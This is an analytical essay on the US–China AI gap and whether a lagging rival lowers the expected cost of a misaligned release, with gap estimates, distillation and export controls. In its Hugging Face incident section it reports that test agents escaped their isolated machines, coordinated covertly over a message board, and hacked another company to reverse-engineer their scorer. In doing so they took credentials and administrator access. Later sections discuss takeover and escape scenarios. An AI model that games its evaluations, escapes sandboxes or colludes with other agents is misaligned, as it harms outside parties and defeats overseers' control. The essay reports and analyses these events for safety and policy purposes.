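# The US–China AI race and the cost of a misaligned release: does a less capable rival make it safer?

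## What would a misaligned release cost, and how does a rival enter into it?

Most of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems are in the United States and China, and the American companies lead. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, estimates that Chinese companies are about six and a half months behind. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* puts the gap at up to nine months. Politicians mostly discuss this gap in terms of power and trade, but it also matters for safety. Developers cannot yet guarantee that a system will pursue the goals they intended, and a capable system with other goals could do great damage. A lagging rival might make such an accident less harmful or less likely. It might also make one more harmful or more likely, for instance by taking risks to catch up.

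### The developers

Three American companies compete for the top place: Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) lists four more American companies with their own models: xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia.

Dozens of companies in China train competitive models. Some are technology giants, such as Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Others are young firms, such as DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund's side project; Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), a spin-off from Tsinghua University; and Moonshot AI. Even Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a model in June 2026. The models mentioned most often are Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, all named in The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*.

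American AI companies mostly sell access to their models and keep the weights secret. Weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model responds. Most of the leading Chinese companies publish their weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the models.

Few Western developers outside the United States train large models. One that does is Mistral, a French company whose latest model has a trillion parameters, according to Nolan (2026) in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) put the American share of "notable" models in 2024 at 64.5% and the Chinese share at 24.2%, which leaves about 11% for everyone else. The count includes models with top test scores, very wide use or training costs above $1 million.

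### Misalignment and misuse

Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. They leave open whether those intentions are the developer's, the user's or society's. For a misaligned release, the relevant intentions are the developer's. A system that carries out its developer's bad intentions is a different kind of danger, which better engineering would not remove.

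A developer can misalign a system without meaning to. The developer may train it towards a goal that only approximates the intended one. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were right, but did not make the answers right more often. A system may also draw the wrong lesson from good training. In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. A developer can release a misaligned system in good faith because, like this agent, it may look well trained until conditions change.

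Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sorts harms by their cause. In misuse, a user with harmful aims instructs the system to cause harm. In misalignment, the system takes actions that it knows its developer did not intend. A mistake is harm that the system causes without realising it, and structural risks arise among many agents when no single one is at fault. A criminal who gets working attack code from an obedient model has misused it. So has someone who downloads published weights and retrains the model to be destructive, even if the retrained model behaves much like a misaligned one.

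Progress on misalignment need not help with misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that a generally intelligent system that does what people ask would still carry a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise that risk. Much of the risk from AI would therefore remain even if the expected cost of misaligned releases were low.

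### Three ways to release a system

A misaligned release happens when somebody puts a misaligned system to use or makes it available for use, even without a public launch. There are three main routes.

With hosted public access, users reach the model through an app or a programming interface. The developer keeps the weights and can monitor how people use the model, correct it, or switch it off.

A developer that releases a model's weights gives up that control. Hosting sites can take the files down, but anyone who has a copy can keep it, share it and ignore later fixes. A developer may release the same model in both forms in quick succession, as Mistral did when it offered Large 4 as a public preview and published the weights later that month.

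Internal deployment comes before either, and outsiders may never hear of it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) defines it as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. The system then does real work, sometimes with powers no public chatbot has, such as running code on the company's servers. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) suggests that companies may run internal systems with fewer safety constraints and less testing, but calls this speculative because outsiders see so little.

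### The expected cost

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. For one developer, the expected cost of a misaligned release is

C = m × D(k, d)

Here m is the chance that the developer releases a misaligned system within a fixed period, say a year. D is the average damage such a release would do, which rises with the system's capability, k, and falls with the strength of society's defences, d. The total is the leader's C plus the follower's C.

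The letter m covers two steps. Training has to produce a misaligned system, and the developer has to use it anyway, because its tests missed the problem or because it decided not to wait. Better alignment research lowers the chance of the first, and more patient testing lowers the chance of the second.

Capability matters because, to escape human control, a system has to be able to deceive its overseers, carry out long plans, copy itself to other machines and resist attempts to shut it down. The defences in d include whatever helps a society resist, absorb and recover from a shock, and adapt afterwards, such as offline backups and computer networks that engineers can split into isolated parts. Bengio and colleagues also stress how critical the systems around a deployed AI are, and what access and permissions the AI has. These factors can count under d as well, since a society that keeps AI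 away from its power grid controls has less to lose.

Adding the two costs is valid even if both developers' systems share a flaw, because expected values add whether or not the events are connected. However, the sum assumes that one disaster doesn't change the damage the other would do. If a single release could destroy everything, the total counts some of the same losses twice. The sum also treats each country as one developer, but each side's C is a sum over companies, so a larger number of developers can offset the greater care each one takes. Ten developers that each have a 1% chance of a misaligned release contribute as much as one developer with a 10% chance, if their systems are equally capable.

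### Two ways a weaker rival might help

The claim that a less capable rival makes a misaligned release less harmful can mean two things, and people who make it do not always say which they mean.

The claim may be about the follower's own accidents. If a Chinese developer releases a misaligned system that is weaker than the best American one, that system may do less harm. In the formula, the follower has a lower k and therefore a lower D.

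It may instead be a claim about the leader's conduct. An American developer with a rival close behind has reason to hurry, while one with a comfortable lead can test for longer, which lowers its m. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, arguing along these lines. He wants democracies to have as large a lead over autocracies as possible, to give them "breathing room" for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

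Either claim can be true while the other is false. For example, the leader might keep racing even if the follower is weak and nearly harmless. Or a large lead might make the leader very careful, but the follower's systems might already be capable enough to cause a catastrophe despite being months behind.

### Why competition can lower everyone's safety

The claim about the leader's conduct rests on a more general idea, the safety race to the bottom. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield describe it among companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Suppose several companies are building similar systems and each would rather finish first than second. Careful testing takes time and money, so a company that cuts its testing can expect to move ahead, and its rivals then cut theirs to recover their places. When all have done so, the order is roughly what it was before,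 and every system is riskier. Each company would have preferred that everybody keep testing, but none could gain by being the only one to do it. Economists call this a collective action problem. Safety ends up below what the competitors themselves would choose. This differs from pollution and other harms to third parties, where a company does too little because the harm falls on strangers. In its charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), OpenAI says it is concerned about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

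The argument depends on a real prize for being first, and Askell and colleagues admit that the prize may be small, since latecomers can use the pioneer's research and learn from its errors. Customers, courts and regulators can also keep safety above a minimum, which is how they explain why drug companies, which also profit from speed, do not race to the bottom in the same way. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise warns that competition does not always reduce safety. These pressures are weaker between the United States and China than within either country, because no court or regulator has authority over both. Bengio and colleagues note that governments may face the same choice between speed and safety as companies, particularly if they believe that other countries are not taking comparable precautions.

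Askell and colleagues observe that in a race without a finishing line, the further behind the second company is, the less reason the front-runner has to trade safety for speed. Formal models may or may not support this.

### What the gap can change

A wider gap can act on four quantities in the formula:

- **The follower's capability, k.** A follower that is further behind has a weaker system to release at any given time.
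- **The follower's chance of a misaligned release, m.** It may rise if the follower skips tests in order to catch up. It may fall if the follower can copy safety methods that the leader has already worked out.
- **The leader's chance of a misaligned release, m.** It may fall if the leader uses the extra time for safety, and stay where it was if the leader uses the time for something else.
- **Society's defences, d.** If the leader's systems show what is coming, defenders have longer to prepare before the follower's systems reach the same level.

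The list omits the leader's own k because the gap is measured back from it. That holds as long as the gap widens because the follower slows down. But some of the people whose views Qian describes would also widen it by speeding up American AI, which would raise the leader's k and therefore the damage that the leader's own misaligned release could do.

An invented example shows how these changes combine. The damage figures are in arbitrary units, and the leader's capability stays the same throughout.

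| | Leader: m × D | Follower: m × D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow gap | 10% × 100 = 10 | 10% × 80 = 8 | 18 |
| Wide gap, leader uses it for safety | 5% × 100 = 5 | 20% × 50 = 10 | 15 |
| Wide gap, leader barely changes | 9% × 100 = 9 | 20% × 50 = 10 | 19 |

In the second row, the follower has a weaker system but takes more risks, and its expected cost rises from 8 to 10. The total still falls because the leader has halved its chance of an accident. The follower is the same in the third row, but the total is higher than with a narrow gap. The wide gap lowers the total only if the leader's m drops from 10% to below 8%.

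Defences can change the comparison again. Suppose the longer wait in the third row gives defenders time to prepare, which reduces the damage from the follower's release from 50 to 40. The follower's expected damage is then 8 and the total is 17, slightly less than with the narrow gap, even though the leader is hardly more careful.

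## How far behind are Chinese AI developers?

The gap can be measured as the number of months between the release of the best Chinese model and the release of the first American model to score as high on the same tests. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, scores 144.6. The first American models to reach that level were OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, both released on 16 April 2025, so DeepSeek was about seven and a half months behind.

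That figure is approximate, because Epoch's margin of error for DeepSeek-V3.2's score runs from about 141 to 147. If the true score is at the top of that range, the comparable American model is xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, and the gap shrinks to about five months. If it is at the bottom, the gap is at least ten months, since OpenAI's o3-mini had reached 141 by the end of January.

Another way to measure the gap is to estimate how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the independent blogger scaling01 (2026) extends the trend in Chinese scores and expects a Chinese model to match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview around March 2027, 11 months after its launch. The backward-looking gap on the same trend lines was only about six months in July 2026. The two figures would be equal if both countries improved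 at the same steady rate, but Mythos Preview was an unusually large step. Anyone preparing defences against a Chinese model as capable as Mythos needs the forward-looking figure. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, expects a shorter wait, with Chinese organisations able to deploy such a model widely by the end of 2026.

### The main estimates

Epoch finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Tom's Hardware cites a more recent Epoch comparison, in which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

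In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine sets of tasks in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It scored the results with a method that psychologists developed for examinations. The method estimates each AI model's ability and each task's difficulty, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between the two. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means that GPT-5.5 has about a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving. CAISI (2026) judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months before the tests.

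Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), looked only at hacking and found a smaller gap. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February. In a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The gap was therefore four to seven months, compared with six to ten for the open-weight models AISI tested in 2025.

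The evidence that the gap is narrowing may already be out of date. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made large jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, and AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will make the same jumps. AISI and CAISI later jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on flaws in the Chrome browser. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models.

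The highest recent figure, nine months, is a projection. In September 2026, Mozilla estimated a gap of three to six months for open-weight models. In November, Tom's Hardware suggested that new American restrictions could widen that gap to nine months, but did not explain how it reached that number.

| Source | Models | Tests | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best Chinese and American models | General index | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
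| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, level with GPT-5 | Five fields, some tests private | About 8 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, level with Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.5 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3, between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | Own estimate of the Epoch score | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Tom's Hardware, November 2026 | Chinese models in general | None (projection) | Up to 9 |

### Why the estimates differ

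Much of the spread comes from the choice of tests. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published results on 35 tests it had chosen. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work, in which a model carries out many steps by itself, and that none tested hacking or biology. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, K3 still scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which is seven months older.

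Even two general indexes can show different gaps for the same model. K3 was less than two months behind on the index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Agentic tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of that index, and K3 is good at both. NDTV reported that K3 was also the first Chinese model to top the coding leaderboard of another company, Arena. So a Chinese developer can be level with the Americans at programming and still be half a year behind overall.

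Another weakness of public tests is that their questions can end up in a model's training data, and developers can train specifically for them. CAISI therefore included two private sets of tasks and committed to its choice of tests in advance. On three mathematics competitions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96% or 97%, at most three points below GPT-5.5. But on the private tests, it scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78% at rewriting programs in another programming language, and 46% against 79% on abstract puzzles. On the tests that DeepSeek selected for its own report, V4 had looked about as good as American models that were only two months old.

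The drop does not prove that DeepSeek trained on the public questions, because the private tests also measured different skills. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on one public science test, so at least that result was genuine. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes DeepSeek's own estimate that V4 is about three to six months behind.

A small lead in test scores can be a long lead in time. If every good model scores above 90% on a test, as in CAISI's mathematics results, months of progress may add only a few points. Some claims that China has caught up nevertheless compare scores instead of dates. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, quoted in Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026), concludes that the gap has "effectively closed" because Anthropic's top model led by just 2.7% in March 2026.

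It is also unclear whether the gap is growing, since it widens over time in CAISI's results and narrows in AISI's. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* disputes CAISI's picture because the gap has stayed fairly constant on Artificial Analysis's index, and adds that a government agency probably has a political agenda. The choice of tests therefore affects the measured trend even more than the measured size of the gap.

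All these measurements use public release dates, which probably makes the American lead look smaller than it is. Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview six weeks before its launch. An article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, argues that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. The article therefore adds two months to the American lead. That figure is a personal guess, but the correction matters here because a misaligned system can also do damage during internal deployment.

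### Why the gap is not larger

The Americans' largest advantage is compute, the processing power needed to train and run models. The United States produces 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, according to IFP, which attributes the gap to export controls on chipmaking equipment. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced chipmaking machines, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019, according to 80,000 Hours. Chinese developers also have less money to spend on compute, as Kyle Chan told a congressional committee.

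Chinese developers have much more compute than China produces, because they also buy, smuggle and rent American chips. Even so, ChinaTalk cites an IFP estimate that the top American developers have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones. From the way capabilities have grown with compute in the past, IFP infers that this advantage alone should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of compute would be worth about 3.25 months. If that rate is constant, the expected gap in months is

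G = 3.25 × log₂(R) − X

R is the ratio of American to Chinese compute, and X is the number of months that Chinese developers regain by other means. IFP attributes about 6.5 months to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. That leaves a gap of 13 − 6.5 = 6.5 months, close to what Epoch measures. 80,000 Hours compares the benefit of distillation to having four times as many chips, which is two doublings and so also 6.5 months.

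Distillation saves compute because the follower trains on the leader's finished solutions and doesn't have to repeat the trial and error that produced them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever worked. American developers now use more than half of their compute for this and related methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. The follower can also target particular skills by choosing what to ask the leader's model, as the think tank CNAS (2026) explains.

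Many companies distil their own models, or other models with permission. American developers object when competitors distil their models against their terms of service. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) cited Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. In September 2026 Anthropic reported more than 180 million messages from five Chinese companies in five months, most of them from Alibaba.

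The 6.5 months for distillation are the weakest part of the estimate. IFP based the number partly on experiments by DeepSeek. In one, a small DeepSeek model learned from 800,000 examples written by the company's own best model, and its score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. These experiments show that a small model can learn a great deal from a large one, but it is much harder to infer from them how much a large Chinese model gains from an American one, especially if the American developer hides part of the output.

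Some specialists doubt that distillation matters so much. Beren (2026), who distils models at the AI company Zyphra, thinks that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point and that the large gains come from the reinforcement learning afterwards (*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*). Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* looks at what the three companies in Anthropic's first disclosure used Claude for and judges the impact "very mixed".

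The match with Epoch's measured gap is not conclusive, because anything else that saves Chinese developers six or seven months would fit equally well. ChinaTalk's author prefers the term "drafting", which comes from cycling in another rider's slipstream. Drafting includes distillation, training data that becomes much cheaper after a few months, methods that others have already proven, and stolen or leaked secrets. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how researchers gossip, change jobs and reconstruct other companies' breakthroughs from public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. ChinaTalk's author thinks that drafting as a whole saves Chinese developers somewhat more than 6.5 months, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without it.

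IFP's own report on automated AI research uses different numbers. It puts the American compute advantage at about ten times and the present lead at about eight months, and it cites an American industry estimate that countering distillation would add about seven months, for a total of 15. At 3.25 months per doubling, however, a tenfold compute advantage would be worth only about 11 months. The industry also has a commercial reason to blame distillation for its rivals' success. It still seems plausible that distillation roughly halves the gap, and Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, quoted in the Hindustan Times article, likewise estimates that the gap could almost double without it. But nobody has measured the effect directly.

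### What could widen or close the gap

Renting is the main way Chinese companies get American compute. Export rules stopped Nvidia from selling them its best chips but did not stop them from using the same chips in data centres abroad, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. 80,000 Hours describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives because sending the training data over the internet could have taken months. The White House has asserted that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand.

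The US Department of Commerce has since tightened the rules for overseas data centres. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai has postponed releases of its GLM models because it has less access to advanced chips. If the restrictions hold, closing this gap in the controls will probably hurt Chinese developers more than closing any earlier one did.

Chinese companies can still get chips by other routes. In 2026 they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards whose performance is just below the export limits. The United States also approved sales of the H200, a powerful Nvidia AI chip, but the Chinese government told its companies to hold off to protect domestic chipmakers. IFP estimates that much stricter controls on chips and chipmaking machines could raise the American compute advantage from ten times to well over 100 times. Combined with measures against distillation, they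 might extend the American lead to more than two years in the best case. IFP is campaigning for these controls, and its best case assumes that Congress and the government adopt and enforce them well.

American developers are already trying to stop distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide most of the reasoning their models write out before answering, and they use automatic filters to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic has also begun to charge for suspicious requests that Claude refuses, so distillers pay even for failed attempts. Anthropic says these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. Testers at OpenAI used to recover the hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now do so in less than 1%.

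Both companies are assessing their own defences, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk describes a grey market in China that resells access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, some of which also sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, an answer and a short summary, and models trained on these reconstructions improved greatly.

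The defences are weakest in programming, since customers need to see the code a model writes and most of the actions it takes. A Chinese developer can test the code, keep what works and train on it without seeing the model's reasoning. Programming is also the skill that could speed up AI research most, so a defence that doesn't protect it may do little to widen the gap. Chinese developers could replace some of the lost data with work by human experts, since China has plenty of them. Beren suspects they have preferred distillation because it is much cheaper and easier.

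In the longer run, Chinese chips could make export controls less effective, but they are still far behind Nvidia's. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can perform about 2 quadrillion operations per second in low-precision arithmetic, while Tom's Hardware gives 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200 when it runs AI models. Huawei could make up for weaker chips by using more of them, but China can't make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips used Chinese-made memory in 2026, and the rest depended on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. DeepSeek is nevertheless adapting its software to Huawei's chips to rely less on Nvidia's.

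## Does a less capable misaligned model do less damage?

Other things being equal, a less capable system does less damage. Most serious attacks take many steps, and a model that fails at one of them gets no further, as happened to GLM-5.2 in AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network. Defenders may also have better AI than a Chinese system that trails the American ones. They could use it to fix weaknesses before the rogue system finds them, or to track the system down after it escapes.

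In the damage term D(k, d), k is lower because the follower's model is less capable. The defenders' better AI raises d, but only if people use it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In the clearest real case, in July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, and each agent was supposed to work alone on an isolated virtual computer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the trouble to a research model that the company never meant to release. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave each other messages on a server that supplied them with software, and they reached the internet through the same server.

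Two employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behavior. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks, but they expected the automatic scorer to check their methods. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their results.

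The harm was small. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder got into a limited set of internal datasets and obtained several credentials, but that the company found no sign of tampering with public models. The agents also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Nobody had released the main model to the public, and the agents were only taking a test. They still acted on other companies' computers, so the incident gives some idea of what a misaligned system can do before public launch.

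Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a swarm of agents as misaligned as those in the incident, but more capable, could have caused catastrophic damage. He worries that within six to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gives no calculation for the date or the amount. But the incident supports the general point that damage rises with capability. The agents had to find and combine unknown flaws to get out of their isolated computers. Equally misaligned agents without this skill would have stayed inside and failed their tests.

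The incident also shows that a model's test scores understate what thousands of cooperating copies can do. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents together achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved even with much more time. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own results, because the information would help the others. Chinese developers have fewer chips on which to run copies, which may further handicap the follower's systems. That handicap disappears if a system can hijack other people's computers.

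### Can stronger AI contain a weaker one?

Carl Shulman, who has long studied the risk of an AI takeover, thinks aligned AI could contain misaligned AI that appears later. He imagines an aligned AI that people can trust to do AI research and to run industry and security forces. This AI could develop technology as far as it will go and build an enormous industrial base, partly from unclaimed resources in space. Any misaligned AI released afterwards would have far too few resources to compete, even if it caught up technologically.

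Shulman applies this argument to particular weapons. Physical barriers, detection and sterilisation could stop biological attacks. Defenders vastly wealthier than an attacker could find almost any software flaw the attacker could, and build far more secure systems. They could meet each nuclear attack with millions of drones and interceptors. Shulman also argues that if some technology let a small group destroy a much larger civilisation, the larger civilisation would discover it first and could enforce a ban.

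The argument requires alignment to work well enough for people to hand over research, factories and security forces to AI. Shulman accepts this, and attributes the need for a lasting ban on dangerous AI almost entirely to alignment failures. The aligned AI also needs time to turn its head start into resources. A seven-month lead on today's tests is a much smaller advantage than an industrial base in space, although it could grow if AI research speeds up. People must also allow the AI to expand, and one critic replied that most would want to rein in such a powerful AI, however well its makers said they had aligned it. The critic added that AI might become able to take over the world before it could build much in space.

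*The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), by alignment researcher Paul Christiano, considers whether misaligned AI would have an advantage even without a head start. The title comes from a proof about games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy, so both would win, which is impossible. By analogy, whatever strategy a misaligned AI could use to gain influence, humans with aligned AI and the same resources should have one about as good. If misaligned AI controlled 1% of the world's resources, humans could then expect to keep roughly 99% of the influence over the future.

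The assumption requires that people have a strategy available that is as good as their opponent's, though they need not copy it move by move. To use that strategy, they need an AI as competent as the misaligned one, and they must not hold it back through their own mistakes. A misaligned AI has no supervisors who could hold it back in this way. Some people may also give a misaligned AI resources because they believe at the time that doing so is a good idea.

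The analogy is weakest where one side has more to lose from destruction. Suppose humans and a misaligned AI are equally strong, and each has a 50% chance of ending up in control if neither attacks. An attack by either side has a 60% chance of winning it control and a 40% chance of destroying everything. The AI values control at 100 and everything else at 0, so it prefers attacking (60) to waiting (50). Humans value control at 100, survival under the AI at 70 and destruction at 0. Their expected value is 42 (0.6 × 70) if they wait for the AI to attack, 60 (0.6 × 100) if they attack first, and 70 if they surrender. They should therefore surrender, even though the AI is no stronger than they are.

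Humans would not face this choice if they had a large enough advantage over misaligned AIs. In the discussion of his *Six thoughts on AI safety*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that people should be able to hold off misaligned AIs that they completely dominate. He compares this to the nuclear balance between the United States and North Korea, rather than the one between the United States and Russia.

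Such dominance would come mostly from the defenders' greater resources, which Shulman and Christiano both rely on in their arguments. An escaped system would probably start with a few stolen computers, while aligned AI would have most of the world's data centres. That would be true whether the system came from Beijing or San Francisco. A Chinese system would also be half a year behind, but that is a much smaller disadvantage.

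### Attack may be easier than defence

An attacker needs only one weak point, so defenders have to protect them all. Excellent computer security will not prevent a catastrophe if a misaligned system can cause one through biology alone. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) concludes that good AI systems would fail to stop bad ones in many scenarios. His reasons include the imbalance between attack and defence, limited resources, and people's reluctance to trust even the good systems.

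One of Barak's critics makes a similar point by comparing the problem to deflecting an asteroid. This is possible in principle, but people in 1825 could not have done it with a few years' notice. Advanced AI might produce several dangerous technologies within a few years, and defenders would need to counter each one in time. Barak replies that he never claimed a good outcome was guaranteed, only that a completely dominated AI should be containable.

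Their discussion also shows how uncertain the balance is. One participant thinks a small group of experts could in principle build mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules, and that these would probably kill most people. Another thinks building them would be too hard and that people could eventually counter them. If the first is right, an AI system would need only the skills of good human experts to be extremely dangerous, and a model some months behind the best could have those skills.

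Defenders also have to obey the law, and they may have trouble using the best AI. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion, an attack by one of the most capable American models, with the help of AI, and then wanted AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The leading commercial models' safety filters blocked the attack code in the log because they could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran the analysis on GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model months behind the frontier, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

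This work was done after the fact, so it does not show that a weaker model could have stopped the attack. Activity had dropped sharply by 13 July, which Wijk and colleagues attribute to many agents' runs ending and to a lack of useful discoveries about the scorer. OpenAI did not begin to stop the tests until 19 July.

Defenders also cannot assume that one AI system will restrain another. The attack involved two OpenAI models, and agents running the publicly known one, GPT-5.6 Sol, copied private data from Hugging Face. During the main phase, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board joined in. Some agents refused, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data, but they did not stop the attack. Systems from different developers might check each other better if their training has not given them the same faults.

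Better defence does not always require better AI, however. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the agents used familiar techniques with new speed and autonomy. Companies can still protect themselves by isolating the computers that run untrusted code, giving each program as little access as possible and replacing credentials often. If so, defenders could make good use of a few months' notice even without the best models.

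### A delay is not a defence

Some harms from AI require only a certain level of capability. A system that reaches that level can cause them even if someone else has a better system, unless someone has used the better system to guard against them.

In *Red Lines*, a CNAS report, Remler (2026) wants the US government to measure the risk of Chinese AI by what the models can do, not only by how far behind they are. He argues that relative rankings make policymakers complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks. Remler mainly has the Chinese state and other malicious users in mind, but a misaligned system could do the same damage with the same skills. OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open-source ones, to match the capabilities of its July agents soon.

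AI systems may not need to be very capable to defeat humanity. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that systems with roughly human abilities could do so by outnumbering people and acquiring more resources. On this view, a follower's slightly weaker systems are safe only until they reach that level too.

Suppose that the leader's best system becomes able to shut down a country's hospitals in January, and that the follower is seven months behind. The follower's system gains the same ability in August. If the hospitals have not improved their defences, a misaligned release in August does as much damage as one would have done in January. The gap has postponed the danger without reducing it. For any given capability k, the reduction in damage due to the gap is

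D(k, d in January) − D(k, d in August)

The follower's lag doesn't reduce the damage if defences stay the same. Suppose the leader's model would do 100 units of damage in January, and defenders reduce the harm from an attack of any given strength by 5% a month. If the follower matches that model in August, the damage would be about 70. But the follower's systems keep improving. If their progress raises the damage by 10% a month, the net increase is 4.5% a month (1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045), and the damage is back to about 100 by the following April. A longer gap would delay that date, but the damage would keep rising unless defences improved faster than capabilities.

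The period over which we count expected damage can obscure this. In the calendar year of the example, the leader has a dangerous system for 12 months and the follower for only five, so the follower looks much safer. In the next year, both have one for all 12 months.

If Amodei's forecast is right, American agents could become able to take over the internet between March and September 2027. With a gap of seven months, Chinese agents would follow between October 2027 and April 2028. In those seven months, the owners of websites and data centres could repair a lot of software, but they probably couldn't replace old equipment that no longer receives updates.

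Extra months could matter more later than they do now. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that having six months instead of two for certain alignment work could make an enormous difference once AI can speed up its own development and might hack the servers it runs on. He was talking about time to make AI safe, but defenders could use the same months to prepare for the follower's systems.

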